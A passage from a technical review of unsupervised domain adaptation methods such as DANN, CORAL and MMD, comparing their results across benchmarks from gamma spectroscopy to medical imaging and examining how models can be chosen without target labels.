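The developers also ran the same code on a standard shift from photographs to sketches in the DomainNet dataset, and every method except CORAL beat the source-only model. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain DANN's failures on WILDS. CORAL's failures are harder to interpret because it also did badly on DomainNet.

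The results may understate what alignment can do. DANN and CORAL were old methods by 2021, and the tests pooled all of a dataset's source domains into one, even when the data came from many cameras or thousands of reviewers. On iWildCam, the unlabelled images came from different camera traps than the target images, so no method could align its features with the target.

### From simulated to measured gamma spectra

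Alignment did much better in a test on radiation detectors. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, trained networks to identify a radioactive isotope from its gamma spectrum, the number of photons detected at each energy. Labelled spectra are much easier to simulate than to measure.

The source data were about 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes. The target data were 15,091 spectra measured with handheld lanthanum bromide detectors and 10,440 measured with handheld sodium iodide detectors. The networks adapted to 70% of the measured spectra without their labels, and the rest were used for validation and testing.

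A separate test adapted networks from one simulator to another. Each spectrum came from a mixture of up to 14 of 55 isotopes, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well a network predicted their proportions.

Lalor and colleagues tried seven adaptation methods on five networks, with ten runs of each combination. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Target | Source-only | Deep CORAL | DAN | DANN | Target-only |
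|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum bromide detector | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Sodium iodide detector | 76.4% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Second simulator (score) | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.890 |

DANN closed 63% and 56% of the gap on the two detectors and improved all five networks on both. Its average gain of 13 to 15 points was well above the standard deviation between its runs, which was about two to four points. On the second simulator, DANN closed only 12% of the gap, while DAN barely changed the average and Deep CORAL lowered it slightly.

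For some isotopes, the reason for the improvement is fairly clear. On potassium-40 spectra, the source-only model relied on a 32 keV peak that the lanthanum bromide detector itself produces, and it identified only 17% of the spectra correctly. A network adapted with DAN relied instead on the isotope's characteristic line at 1,460 keV and identified 83% correctly. The source-only model also responded to peaks from trace contaminants, probably because the simulations did not include them.

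Plots of the features poorly reflected these gains. When Lalor and colleagues projected the features into two dimensions, the two domains overlapped much more after adaptation to the second simulator, but the score rose only slightly. On the measured spectra, the plots changed little, although accuracy rose by double digits. A two-dimensional plot can miss differences that matter to the classifier.

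The test is easier than most deployments in two ways. A network trained on labelled measurements made no errors, so the isotopes are easy to separate once a network has trained on real spectra. The researchers also split the measured spectra at random, so the unlabelled training spectra and the test spectra came from the same measurements and set of shielding arrangements. They kept the labels of the target validation set and do not rule out using them to choose each method's settings, which would somewhat inflate the gains.

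### Sounds recorded on different devices

In acoustic scene classification, a network identifies the kind of place where a short recording was made, such as a park, a bus or a metro station. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (Dileep, Sharma and Rajan, 2026) tests networks trained on 10,215 labelled clips recorded on one device and adapted to five others. Each target device supplied 750 unlabelled clips for adaptation and 330 for testing.

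Two of the target devices were real and three were simulated. The recordings for the simulated devices were filtered versions of recordings from the source device, so they differed from the originals only in the device's effect on the sound.

| Network | Source-only, same device | Source-only, new devices | DANN, new devices | Range of changes with DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST, a pretrained transformer | 84.5% | 63.9% | 72.0% | +0.5 to +13.0 points |
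| DcaseNet, a pretrained convolutional network | 72.2% | 56.7% | 69.7% | +8.8 to +17.5 points |
| Small convolutional network, not pretrained | 61.2% | 24.5% | 31.5% | −5.7 to +30.4 points |

DANN recovered 84% of the accuracy that DcaseNet lost when the recording device changed. This figure may overstate the benefit of unlabelled data, because DcaseNet's pretraining included labelled scenes from related datasets, possibly recorded on some of the same devices.

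The small network's results varied much more. DANN raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 55% on one real device but lowered it by about five percentage points on two simulated ones. These losses could be due to chance, since each test set has only 330 clips and Dileep and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

CDAN averaged 38.2% on the small network, better than DANN, but failed to converge on PaSST. The researchers suggest that PaSST's class predictions changed too much during training to guide the alignment, but they leave a proper test to future work.

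### New parameter ranges in engineering simulations

Engineers often use a numerical simulation to check a design. A neural surrogate is a network that approximates the simulation with much less computation, but it may be inaccurate for designs outside the range of its training examples. The target inputs are easy to generate because they are descriptions of new designs, but each label requires running the simulation.

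*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of four simulation tasks: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. Each task splits the range of one important parameter into separate source and target ranges. The benchmark therefore tests transfer from one part of a simulation to another, not to real machines.

In one study, researchers did 1,508 training runs with Deep CORAL, DANN and two other alignment methods. For every network, the best combination of adaptation method and selection rule gave a lower average target error than no adaptation. Deep CORAL, or a variant of it, was in 9 of the 13 best combinations, and DANN was in two. But picking the best combination requires knowing the target errors, so a developer could not count on matching these results.

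The table gives the change in error for the most accurate adapted network on each task. The last column is for an error that engineers care about, such as the error in stress along a line through the metal sheet.

| Task | Average error, source | Average error, target | Engineering error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.199 | 0.117 → 0.101 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 | 0.032 → 0.132 |
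| Electric motor | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 | 0.044 → 0.040 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 | 0.023 → 0.030 |

Adaptation cut the average target error by about a quarter on every task. But on sheet metal forming, the engineering error, which measures how far off the predicted stress is along a particular line, quadrupled. An engineer who needed that stress would have been better off with the unadapted network.

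Source errors also fell by 21% to 26% on three of the tasks, almost as much as target errors did. On sheet metal forming and the electric motor, these networks were nearly as accurate on the target as on the source before any adaptation, so there was little gap to close. The alignment penalty may therefore have acted mainly as a general regulariser, which reduces errors in both domains. Aligning with unrelated data, the control that Zhang and Yao used for CORAL on audio, could help to test this.

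If a parameter such as thickness determines how a sheet bends, alignment may also discard information the network needs by mapping thick and thin sheets to the same features. The surrogates in SIMSHIFT partly avoid this because they also receive the geometry directly. Setinek and colleagues did not test whether lost information caused the worse engineering errors.

### Moods inferred from phones and wristbands

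People differ in more ways than microphones do. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The students also reported their feelings several times a day, for a total of 53,139 reports. The networks had to predict from the sensor data whether a report would be high or low on measures such as stress.

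The score is the probability that a model ranks a random "high" report above a random "low" one, so chance is 0.5. On new people from the same year, an ordinary network averaged 0.554 over 20 combinations of year and measure, while DANN and Deep CORAL both averaged 0.566. Neither differed significantly from the ordinary network after correction for multiple comparisons.

The results were worse between years, when the participants, phones and study procedures all changed, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate their effects. For the four measures available in every year, the best adaptation methods were no better than the best supervised models, averaging 0.529 compared with 0.538.

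Adaptation had little predictive signal to build on here. Even when trained on people's earlier data and tested on the same people's later data, the best sensor-based models averaged only 0.598. In the same setting, simply averaging a person's own reports from the previous 24 hours scored between 0.69 and 0.75, depending on the measure, but this requires labels from that person.

### How a higher score can mislead

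In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) warn against reading one metric alone. They combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States and trained models to predict an incident's severity, measured by the number of victims, from details such as the type of place and, in some tests, the attacker's age. They trained on three databases and tested on the fourth.

The hardest target was the Gun Violence Archive, with 6,162 incidents. It has no information on the attackers or the type of place, and only 2 or 11 of its incidents belong to the most severe class, depending on the definition. An unadapted model found none of them, and DANN raised recall, the share found, to 0.28 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.47).

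Low precision undermines this apparent success. DANN's average precision, the share of incidents labelled severe that really were, was 0.0019. A model with that precision would have to flag about 1,600 incidents to find 3 of the 11 severe ones. Flagging 28% of the incidents at random would give the same recall on average and about the same precision.

Sharma and Sharma argue that DANN improved how the model ranks incidents by severity. Recall at a single threshold can't establish this, and they report a measure that covers all thresholds only for the unadapted models. They also compared DANN's neural network with a model based on decision trees, not with an unadapted neural network, so the change in recall may have nothing to do with adversarial training.

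Another of their experiments shows that recall can rise easily without adaptation. They hid the five missing features in all the databases and retrained the tree-based model. Its recall on the Gun Violence Archive rose from 0 to 0.745, but its precision was only 0.002, because it labelled nearly everything as severe.

CORAL did no better on the Archive, where its recall stayed at 0. On the other three databases it lowered recall by 0.49, 0.68 and 0.49. The exact size of these losses is uncertain, because Sharma and Sharma give conflicting baselines for what they describe as the same set of configurations. For one database, they report the unadapted model's recall as 0.84 in one place and 0.16 in another.

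### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest gains came on the measured gamma spectra and the acoustic scenes, where the equipment changed but the classes stayed the same. Potassium-40 emits photons of the same energy whichever detector records them, and a change of microphone probably distorts the sounds of a bus and a park in similar ways. Matching the overall distributions is then more likely to match each class with the same class in the other domain. Moving to new countries, reviewers or patients can also change the class proportions and the meaning of the inputs.

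This explanation is a guess, since none of the studies compared the two kinds of shift on the same task. Camelyon17 is also evidence against it, because staining differences between hospitals resemble a change of equipment, yet DANN lost about 14 points there. Altering the colours in the training images may already have removed much of the shift that DANN could have corrected, but the paper gives no DANN results without the colour changes.

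Adapting from simulated to real data may also be a favourable case, because the developer can choose which classes the simulated data contains. The gamma study seems to support this, since its gains were far larger on real detectors than on the second simulator. But the second simulator's task was also harder, with more isotopes and with mixtures instead of single isotopes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the kind of shift.

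The evidence on class proportions is stronger than the evidence on missing classes, because RLSbench varied the proportions directly and found that alignment performed worse when they differed greatly. Nobody has run an equivalent test of missing classes on the gamma data, and Lalor and colleagues leave it to future work, though a real detector may well encounter only a few of the 32 isotopes.

MASH-Bench supports missing features as one explanation for why unadapted models fail on the Gun Violence Archive. Hiding the features that the Archive lacks reduced the unadapted model's recall on the other three databases to zero. Correcting the model's predictions for the Archive's true class proportions did not help. No alignment method can restore information that the target inputs do not contain.

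In SIMSHIFT, Setinek and colleagues moved the source and target parameter ranges further apart on the hot rolling task. Errors grew with the distance, but adaptation reduced them at all three distances tested. Adaptation can therefore lower the average error even when the parameter ranges are separate, although part of the reduction may come from general regularisation.

Across the tests, more unlabelled data does not reliably bring larger gains. Changes are in points, with the simulator score multiplied by 100.

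| Test | Unlabelled target examples | Change with DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic scenes | 750 per device | +7 to +13 |
| Gamma spectra, sodium iodide | about 7,300 | +13 |
| Gamma spectra, lanthanum bromide | about 10,600 | +15 |
| FMoW | 173,208 | −0.2 |
| Amazon | 268,761 | −0.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 517,048 | −7.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 600,030 | −13.6 |
| Gamma spectra, second simulator | about 900,000 | +3 |

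The largest gains came with the fewest examples, but these tests differ in too many other ways to suggest that extra data does harm. No study varied only the amount of unlabelled data.

A large gap between the source-only and fully labelled models does not guarantee that adaptation will help either. On FMoW the gap was 24 points, and neither DANN nor CORAL closed any of it. The size of the gap does fit the results on EmoPhone, where there was little accuracy to recover, and on the gamma spectra, where there was a great deal.

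The studies also differ in how they chose their settings. WILDS 2.0 chose them using labels from other domains, and EmoPhone chose them without target labels in its tests between years. Both found little or no benefit from alignment. The gamma study, which found much larger gains, had target validation labels available. Rerunning its tests with settings chosen on simulated data alone would show how much of the gain depends on those labels.

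## How can a model be chosen without target labels?

A developer using domain adaptation has to choose a method, the weight of its alignment loss, the learning rate and when to stop training. Most choices give poor results. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, saved about 4,200 snapshots of DANN networks during training, across 21 shifts with ten random settings for each. Only 25% of the snapshots beat the source-only model on the target.

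In ordinary supervised learning, a developer can choose among snapshots of a network by their accuracy on held-out labelled examples. Here only the source data has labels, so the developer needs a validator, a score that stands in for target accuracy. The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source data, but a network can score well on it and still classify the target badly.

### How the main validators work

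Reverse validation tests whether the labels that a model gives to the target contain enough information to recover the source labels:

1. Train a model with the chosen settings on labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
2. Use it to label the target inputs.
3. Swap the domains. Train a second model with the same settings, treating the target inputs and their predicted labels as the source, and the original source inputs, without labels, as the target.
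4. Measure the second model's accuracy on held-out source examples, whose true labels are known.

The developer repeats this for each candidate setting and keeps the one with the highest score. If the predicted labels were mostly noise, the second model would learn little from them and do badly in step 4. The procedure doubles the training time. It also gives only one score to each full training run, so the developer still needs another rule for choosing when to stop training.

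Reverse validation can also miss an error if the second model repeats it. In the number-line example, the bad mapping reverses every target label. If the second model learns the same mapping, it reverses the labels again and classifies the source perfectly. The first model then scores 100% on reverse validation even though its target accuracy is 0%.

Importance-weighted validation measures error on labelled source examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the target. Each weight is the input's probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Suppose 20% of source images and 60% of target images are blurred. Blurred images then get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and sharp ones get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

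| Model | Error on blurred images | Error on sharp images | Source error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Model A has the lower source error, but model B has the lower weighted error and is the better model for the target. Weighting works under covariate shift if the source contains examples of everything in the target, which rules out the synthetic house numbers.

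Deep embedded validation (DEV) computes the weights by applying a domain classifier to the network's features, then adds a correction to reduce noise. If the features are perfectly aligned, every true weight is 1, so the weighted loss equals the source loss. The correction divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal.

Other validators look at the target predictions or features alone:

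- **Entropy** rewards confident predictions. A model that confidently puts every input in the same class gets a perfect score.
- **Information maximisation** is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It rewards confidence and variety together, so the one-class model scores 0.
- **Soft neighbourhood density** (SND) rewards features that have many close neighbours, which can indicate tight clusters. It also rewards a network that maps every input to the same point.
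- **Cluster agreement** groups the features with a clustering algorithm and checks whether the groups match the predicted classes. Two versions are ClassAMI and V-measure.

Information maximisation gives higher scores to models that spread their predictions evenly across classes, so under label shift it can rank a worse model above a better one. If 90% of the target is positive, a perfect two-class model scores 0.33. A model that confidently labels half of the target positive scores 0.69, although at least 40% of its predictions are wrong.

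No validator can be reliable for every shift. In the four-quadrant example, the available data are the same whichever rule is right, so any score computed from them is the same whether a model's target accuracy is 0% or 100%.

### How researchers tuned the early methods

Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation for their small networks on Amazon reviews, but not for the image networks that made DANN well known. Bousmalis and colleagues found that reverse validation did not always track target accuracy, and tuned DSN on labelled target images instead.

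Tuning on target labels became normal practice, often without any mention. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with official code, 30 used the full set of target labels to choose models. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

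### Equal tuning shrinks the differences between methods

Musgrave and colleagues then compared methods from 20 papers, along with some simpler baselines, on 19 shifts. Every run started from the source-only network. For each method and shift they tried 100 random settings at each of two feature layers, which implies roughly 100,000 training runs. They first used target labels to pick the best settings, to see what each method could achieve, and averaged five runs with those settings.

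| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| MCD | 94.3% | 84.3% | 61.9% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

Minimum class confusion (MCC) penalises target predictions that split their probability between classes. It was the best single method on both object datasets but one of the weaker ones on digits. DANN did well on all three datasets and beat CDAN and MCD on Office, although published comparisons put it several points behind them there. In papers from 2021, the best method's average lead over DANN reached 20.3 points on one Office-Home shift, but with equal tuning the largest lead was 7.9 points.

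Choosing without target labels reduced accuracy by more than that. On 11 of the shifts, Musgrave and colleagues recorded 1.36 million measurements of validator score and accuracy during training, and used each validator to choose among all the methods and settings. Without a filter, DEV and SND mostly selected networks that did no better than guessing. When the researchers discarded every network whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, the networks DEV selected averaged 68% accuracy on the target, compared with 82% for the best available networks. Information maximisation did slightly better, at 69% compared with 83%. The networks SND selected still did no better than guessing.

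Fixing the method in advance reduced the loss. With DEV, the average loss was 5.5 points for DANN and 3.3 for MCC, though DANN's varied widely between shifts. The validators were also poor at separating good models from mediocre ones. Among models that beat the source-only model on the target, the rank correlation between score and accuracy averaged below 0.3 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

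### Larger tests of validators

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) scored a million snapshots from ten methods on 31 shifts, using 35 versions of eight validators. For six of the methods, including DANN, CDAN and MMD, source accuracy had the highest average correlation with target accuracy. For MCC, ClassAMI had the highest correlation.

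The table compares models chosen with a validator to models chosen with target labels. The first two rows come from this study and the last from Ericsson and colleagues. DomainNet126 is a set of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art in 126 classes.

| Shifts | Source-only | DANN, validator | DANN, labels | MCC, validator | MCC, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.6% | 57.6% | 92.2% | 49.9% | 69.0% |
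| DomainNet126, 12 shifts | 50.3% | 50.3% | 57.2% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Four datasets, 21 shifts | 63.5% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 72.4% |

In the first two rows, selecting models with the validator lost all of DANN's gain. Source accuracy ranked most of the snapshots sensibly but put the unadapted network first, and only the top-ranked network matters when choosing one to deploy. Choosing the unadapted network at least avoids negative transfer. MCC kept nearly all of its gain on DomainNet126, but on the digits, the models selected with its validator were almost eight points worse than no adaptation.

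The third row overstates how well both methods perform, because it uses the best of 15 validators for each. DANN outperformed the source-only model with only three of the 15. All three measure cluster agreement, and V-measure had the best average rank across the six methods tested. Validators also worked better on target examples held out from adaptation, a precaution that earlier studies had often skipped.

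Ericsson and colleagues also tried choosing the model with the smallest distance between source and target features. Across the six methods, the models with the lowest MMD averaged 51.6% on the target and those with the lowest CORAL distance averaged 56.3%, both far below the source-only model's 63.5%. The quantities that alignment methods minimise during training are therefore poor criteria for choosing among the trained networks, as the theory would suggest.

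None of these benchmarks tested reverse validation. Musgrave and colleagues left it out of the 2022 study because it usually scores whole training runs, not single snapshots. The best evidence on it comes from SKADA-Bench, where Lalou and colleagues applied it to 20 methods that adapt fixed features or simple classifiers. Its score correlated with target accuracy at 0.71, compared with 0.56 for importance weighting and at most 0.06 for entropy, DEV and SND. But these correlations pool results from different datasets, so if some datasets are easier than others, a validator can correlate well with accuracy without being able to rank the models for any one dataset. Even for the two best validators, a score near 1 could correspond to a target accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

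Lalou and colleagues did not use reverse validation for deep networks, because training each one twice takes a lot of compute. With the most successful of the validators that need less compute, DANN scored one to five points above the source-only model on three image datasets but 13 points below it on brain recordings (41% versus 54%). Deep CORAL gained eight points on handwritten digits and at most one elsewhere, but never fell below the source-only model.

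### Choosing among methods for medical images

Recent work in medical imaging has the same difficulty. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, used ten adaptation methods to train more than 80,000 snapshots on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. The 11 shifts included changes of hospital, patient group and imaging technique, and every task had two classes. They then used thirteen validators to choose among the snapshots.

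A validator that ranked one method's networks well could tend to rank another method's worse networks higher. On one retinal shift, a score that rewards confident and varied predictions had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for DALN, the method without a separate domain classifier, but −0.42 for a method based on pseudo-labels. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, source loss ranked the snapshots of a single method moderately well (0.57), but the correlation disappeared when Xiong and colleagues pooled the leading candidates from all the methods.

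They tried two remedies. One averages the predictions of all the models the validators choose. The other labels a few target images and picks the snapshot that does best on them.

| How the model was chosen | Average accuracy, 11 shifts |
|---|---|
| 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the other target sets | 74.8% |
| Averaged predictions, no target labels | 78.0% |
| Best validator for each shift, known only in hindsight | 78.2% |
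| 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the other target sets | 79.5% |
| All target labels | 84.5% |

The last figure is probably too high. For the brain scans, it is the accuracy of the best of more than a thousand snapshots, chosen and scored on the same set of about 100 scans. Chance alone moves a score on 100 scans by about three points, and the top snapshot likely benefited from it. Some of the six-point gap between the validators and the ideal choice is therefore due to luck, which no validator could reproduce.

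A companion paper turns the averaged predictions into a validator. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, proceed as follows:

1. Within each adaptation method, every validator nominates one snapshot.
2. The predictions of all the nominated snapshots, averaged over validators and methods, give each target image a reference label.
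3. The snapshot that agrees most with the reference labels, counting both classes equally, becomes the model to deploy.

This choice averaged 84.5% across seven shifts, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for a choice based on target labels. It beat every individual validator on five of the seven shifts.

The method depends on the nominated models being right more often than wrong, and they may not be. In the larger study by Xiong and colleagues, averaging the nominated models in the same way gave only 55.1% on one of the X-ray shifts, where the best validator reached 74.9%. The seven shifts in the companion paper do not include this X-ray shift. The procedure also takes a lot of computing time, because nine methods at three alignment weights require 27 training runs, and each run on the brain scans took 6 to 15 hours.

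### Predicting success from the datasets

It would be cheaper to know before any training whether adaptation is worth trying. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, looked for such a forecast in five collections of chest X-rays. They passed each collection once through a network already trained on X-rays and measured how well its features separated pneumonia from normal images. For each image, the silhouette score is

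(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to images of the same class and b the average distance to images of the other class. The averages for the five collections ran from 0.009 to 0.154, so even the best-separated classes overlapped heavily.

Hossain and colleagues then trained DANN on all 20 source-target pairs. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random normal one. Accuracy rose with class separation in the target (correlation 0.93) and fell with class separation in the source (−0.92). For any two collections, adapting to the one with better-separated classes gave higher accuracy than adapting in the other direction. The researchers suggest that a network can fit an easy source with a few narrow features, while a harder source forces it to learn broader ones.

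The rule predicted all ten pairs correctly. A random order would do the same one time in 120, because the ten predictions all come from putting five collections in order. The paper puts the chance of guessing all ten at one in a thousand, but that figure wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

The forecast also predicts how well the adapted model will do, not whether DANN will improve on the source-only model. Targets with well-separated classes were easier without adaptation too (0.85), so the score seems largely to measure how hard the test images are. A hospital can't change its target, and measuring the target's class separation requires target labels. The finding about sources is easier to use because it needs only source labels. It could help in choosing between public datasets, although it is based on five of them.

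DANN raised the average score from 0.830 to 0.866. For each adapted network, Hossain and colleagues report the highest score it reached on the target evaluation images at any point in training. They say that a deployed model would not achieve this. They don't describe choosing the unadapted networks' scores in the same way, so part of the gain may come from this selection. The study therefore leaves open whether anyone can predict negative transfer.

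### What to check before deployment

Some checks need no target labels. A developer can discard networks that have lost source accuracy, as the 98% filter does, and networks that assign an implausible share of target inputs to one class. The developer can also compare the adapted model's predictions with the source-only model's. If the two disagree on 4% of target inputs, their accuracies differ by at most four points, so adaptation can't have helped or hurt much. If they disagree on 30%, their accuracies could differ by up to 30 points, and the unlabelled data can't show which model is more accurate.

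A small set of target labels can be enough to tell which of two models is more accurate, especially if the developer labels only inputs on which they disagree. Suppose there are two classes, the models disagree on 15% of inputs, and the adapted model is right in two-thirds of those cases, which makes it more accurate by five percentage points overall. Detecting this gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 460 labels on randomly chosen inputs, but only about 70 if all of them are on inputs where the models disagree. With more than two classes, the number rises because both models can be wrong when they disagree.

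Measuring the accuracy itself takes a random sample. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, the 95% margins of error are:

| Labelled target examples | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

These numbers apply separately to each group that matters. To estimate a model's miss rate for pneumonia to within about five percentage points, a hospital needs around 250 labelled pneumonia cases, however many normal images it has.

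The labels for this check must also be different from the ones used to choose the model. If 100 models are all 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 90% on 100 labelled examples. Real snapshots share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is still biased upwards. WILDS 2.0 avoided this by tuning on labels from other domains, where these existed. A developer with a few hundred target labels can keep at least 100, and preferably 250, for a single test of the final model and use the rest to choose or train it. That second use may well raise accuracy more than a better validator would.

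## Do the methods still help on large pretrained networks?

The digit networks in the original DANN experiments started from random weights, so they learned their features entirely from the source and target data. Developers now usually start from a network pretrained on a huge collection of text or images, which may include material much like the target. This makes the source-only baseline more accurate and leaves a smaller gap for adaptation to close. The pretrained features may also already separate the target's classes, and an alignment loss can then make them worse by changing them.

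Pretrained networks can do well without adaptation. In one comparison on Amazon reviews, networks learned from three product categories and classified reviews of a fourth. A convolutional network with adversarial training, published in 2018, averaged 79.2%, while a pretrained language model with no adaptation averaged 89.5%. But alignment can still help pretrained networks. In the acoustic scene tests, DANN raised the accuracy of the two pretrained networks by 8 and 13 points.

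### Adversarial training of language models

The review comparison comes from *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020). Wright and Augenstein fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, with a domain classifier and gradient reversal attached to its third or sixth (final) layer. They also tested the method on recognising rumours among 5,802 tweets about five news events. Each test held out one product category or one event as the target, and adversarial training used the target's examples without their labels.

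| Network | Sentiment, accuracy | Rumours, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| DistilBERT, adversarial at layer 3 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| DistilBERT, adversarial at layer 6 | 89.3 | 61.4 |
| BERT | 91.0 | 63.3 |
| BERT, adversarial at layer 4 | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| BERT, adversarial at layer 12 | 90.6 | 62.5 |

Adversarial training lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons, each time by less than a point. In two-dimensional plots, DistilBERT's features changed only slightly on the reviews. They changed more on the rumours, but the score for the Sydney siege, the event plotted, fell slightly.

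Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained models are already fairly robust to a change of domain. This fits the results on reviews, where DistilBERT scored 91.7% on validation data and 89.5% on a new category. But on rumours, the score fell from 82.4 on validation data to 62.3 on a new event, and adversarial training recovered none of the loss.

The domain loss may have been too weak. Its weight was 0.003, in line with earlier work on text, whereas the original DANN schedule raises it almost to 1. Averaging the predictions of several DistilBERT models, one trained on each source domain and one on all of them, worked better. It gained 0.4 points on sentiment and 1.8 on rumours, but needed four to five times as many parameters.

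### Sentiment transfer with a frozen backbone

Fine-tuning a whole network makes it hard to tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the alignment or from other changes to the pretrained features. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* by freezing the pretrained network, or backbone, and training only a small adapter and classifier on top of it, with about 6.3 million weights.

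The backbones in their main comparison were three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a general model that turns text into vectors, and FinBERT, a version of BERT with further training on financial text. The source data were 71,880 labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews. One target was film reviews and the other was financial news. Tran and colleagues tried three extra losses, alone and together:

- DANN's adversarial loss, with a weight of 0.1.
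- An MMD penalty with a Gaussian kernel, with a weight of 0.05.
- A supervised contrastive loss, also with a weight of 0.05, which pulls together the features of source examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. It doesn't compare the domains.

The table gives macro F1 on financial news, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative sentences.

| Losses added | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | FinBERT |
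|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

For the smallest Qwen model, every combination helped, and DANN with MMD doubled the score. For FinBERT, DANN lowered the score by 10.6 points, and all three losses together lowered it by 13.9. Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the backbone has seen little text like the target but hurts when its features already suit the target. They argue that gradient reversal made FinBERT's adapter discard information that distinguishes financial text from reviews, including some that was useful for judging the financial text's sentiment.

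That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The financial test set has only 93 sentences, so DANN's 10.6-point drop amounts to about ten of them. The alignment losses also had only these sentences, without labels, as examples of the target domain. Most results come from a single run, and the 8B results, which average three runs, had standard deviations of up to 0.118. FinBERT's high baseline may also be partly due to prior exposure to the test data, since a widely used version of FinBERT was trained on labelled sentences from the same dataset.

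The low baselines are also weak evidence that the Qwen models lacked financial knowledge. A classifier that always answered "negative" would score about 0.28 on this test, so the smallest model's 0.309 may mean its classifier gave nearly every sentence the same label. With all three losses, the 8B model scored 0.428 when it adapted directly to financial news, but 0.944 when it adapted to film reviews first. Its frozen features therefore contained the information needed, and the order of training mattered far more than the choice of losses. With the same two-stage training, the 0.6B model scored 0.689, the 4B model 0.793 and FinBERT 0.731.

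On film reviews, whose language is closer to the source, baseline scores ranged from 0.856 to 0.928. Adding losses lowered the score in 14 of 20 cases. The largest drop was 2.8 points, for FinBERT with all three losses, and the largest gain was 0.3. The paper's text puts every difference within 0.6 points, but its table contradicts this. With 872 test sentences, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to use alignment.

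Adversarial training did better in a task where the domains differ mainly in form. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The domains were altered versions of the reasoning, such as paraphrases and translations, that should all get the same label. The detector's label changed in 10% of cases with the full method and in 18% without the DANN loss. Because the versions share a label by design, alignment is less likely to match the wrong classes. However, the language model itself stayed fixed, and this wasn't unsupervised adaptation because the detector learned from labelled examples of every kind of alteration.

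### How self-training adapts without matching features

Self-training repeatedly retrains a network on the source data and on the target examples it labels most confidently. This can work even if the domains remain easy to tell apart, because the classifier only has to put its boundary in the right place for each domain.

Suppose one feature measures how closed the left side of a digit is, which separates 3s from 8s, and another separates photographs from synthetic digits. Values of the first feature are spread evenly from 0 to 2.5 for photographed 3s and from 3.5 to 6 for photographed 8s. The boundary learned from synthetic digits is at 2, so the classifier labels 20% of the photographed 3s as 8s.

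1. Keep only the photographs at least 0.75 from the boundary. These are 3s below 1.25 and all the 8s, and every label is correct.
2. Move the boundary for photographs halfway between the two groups, to 2.375. Only 5% of the 3s are now wrong.
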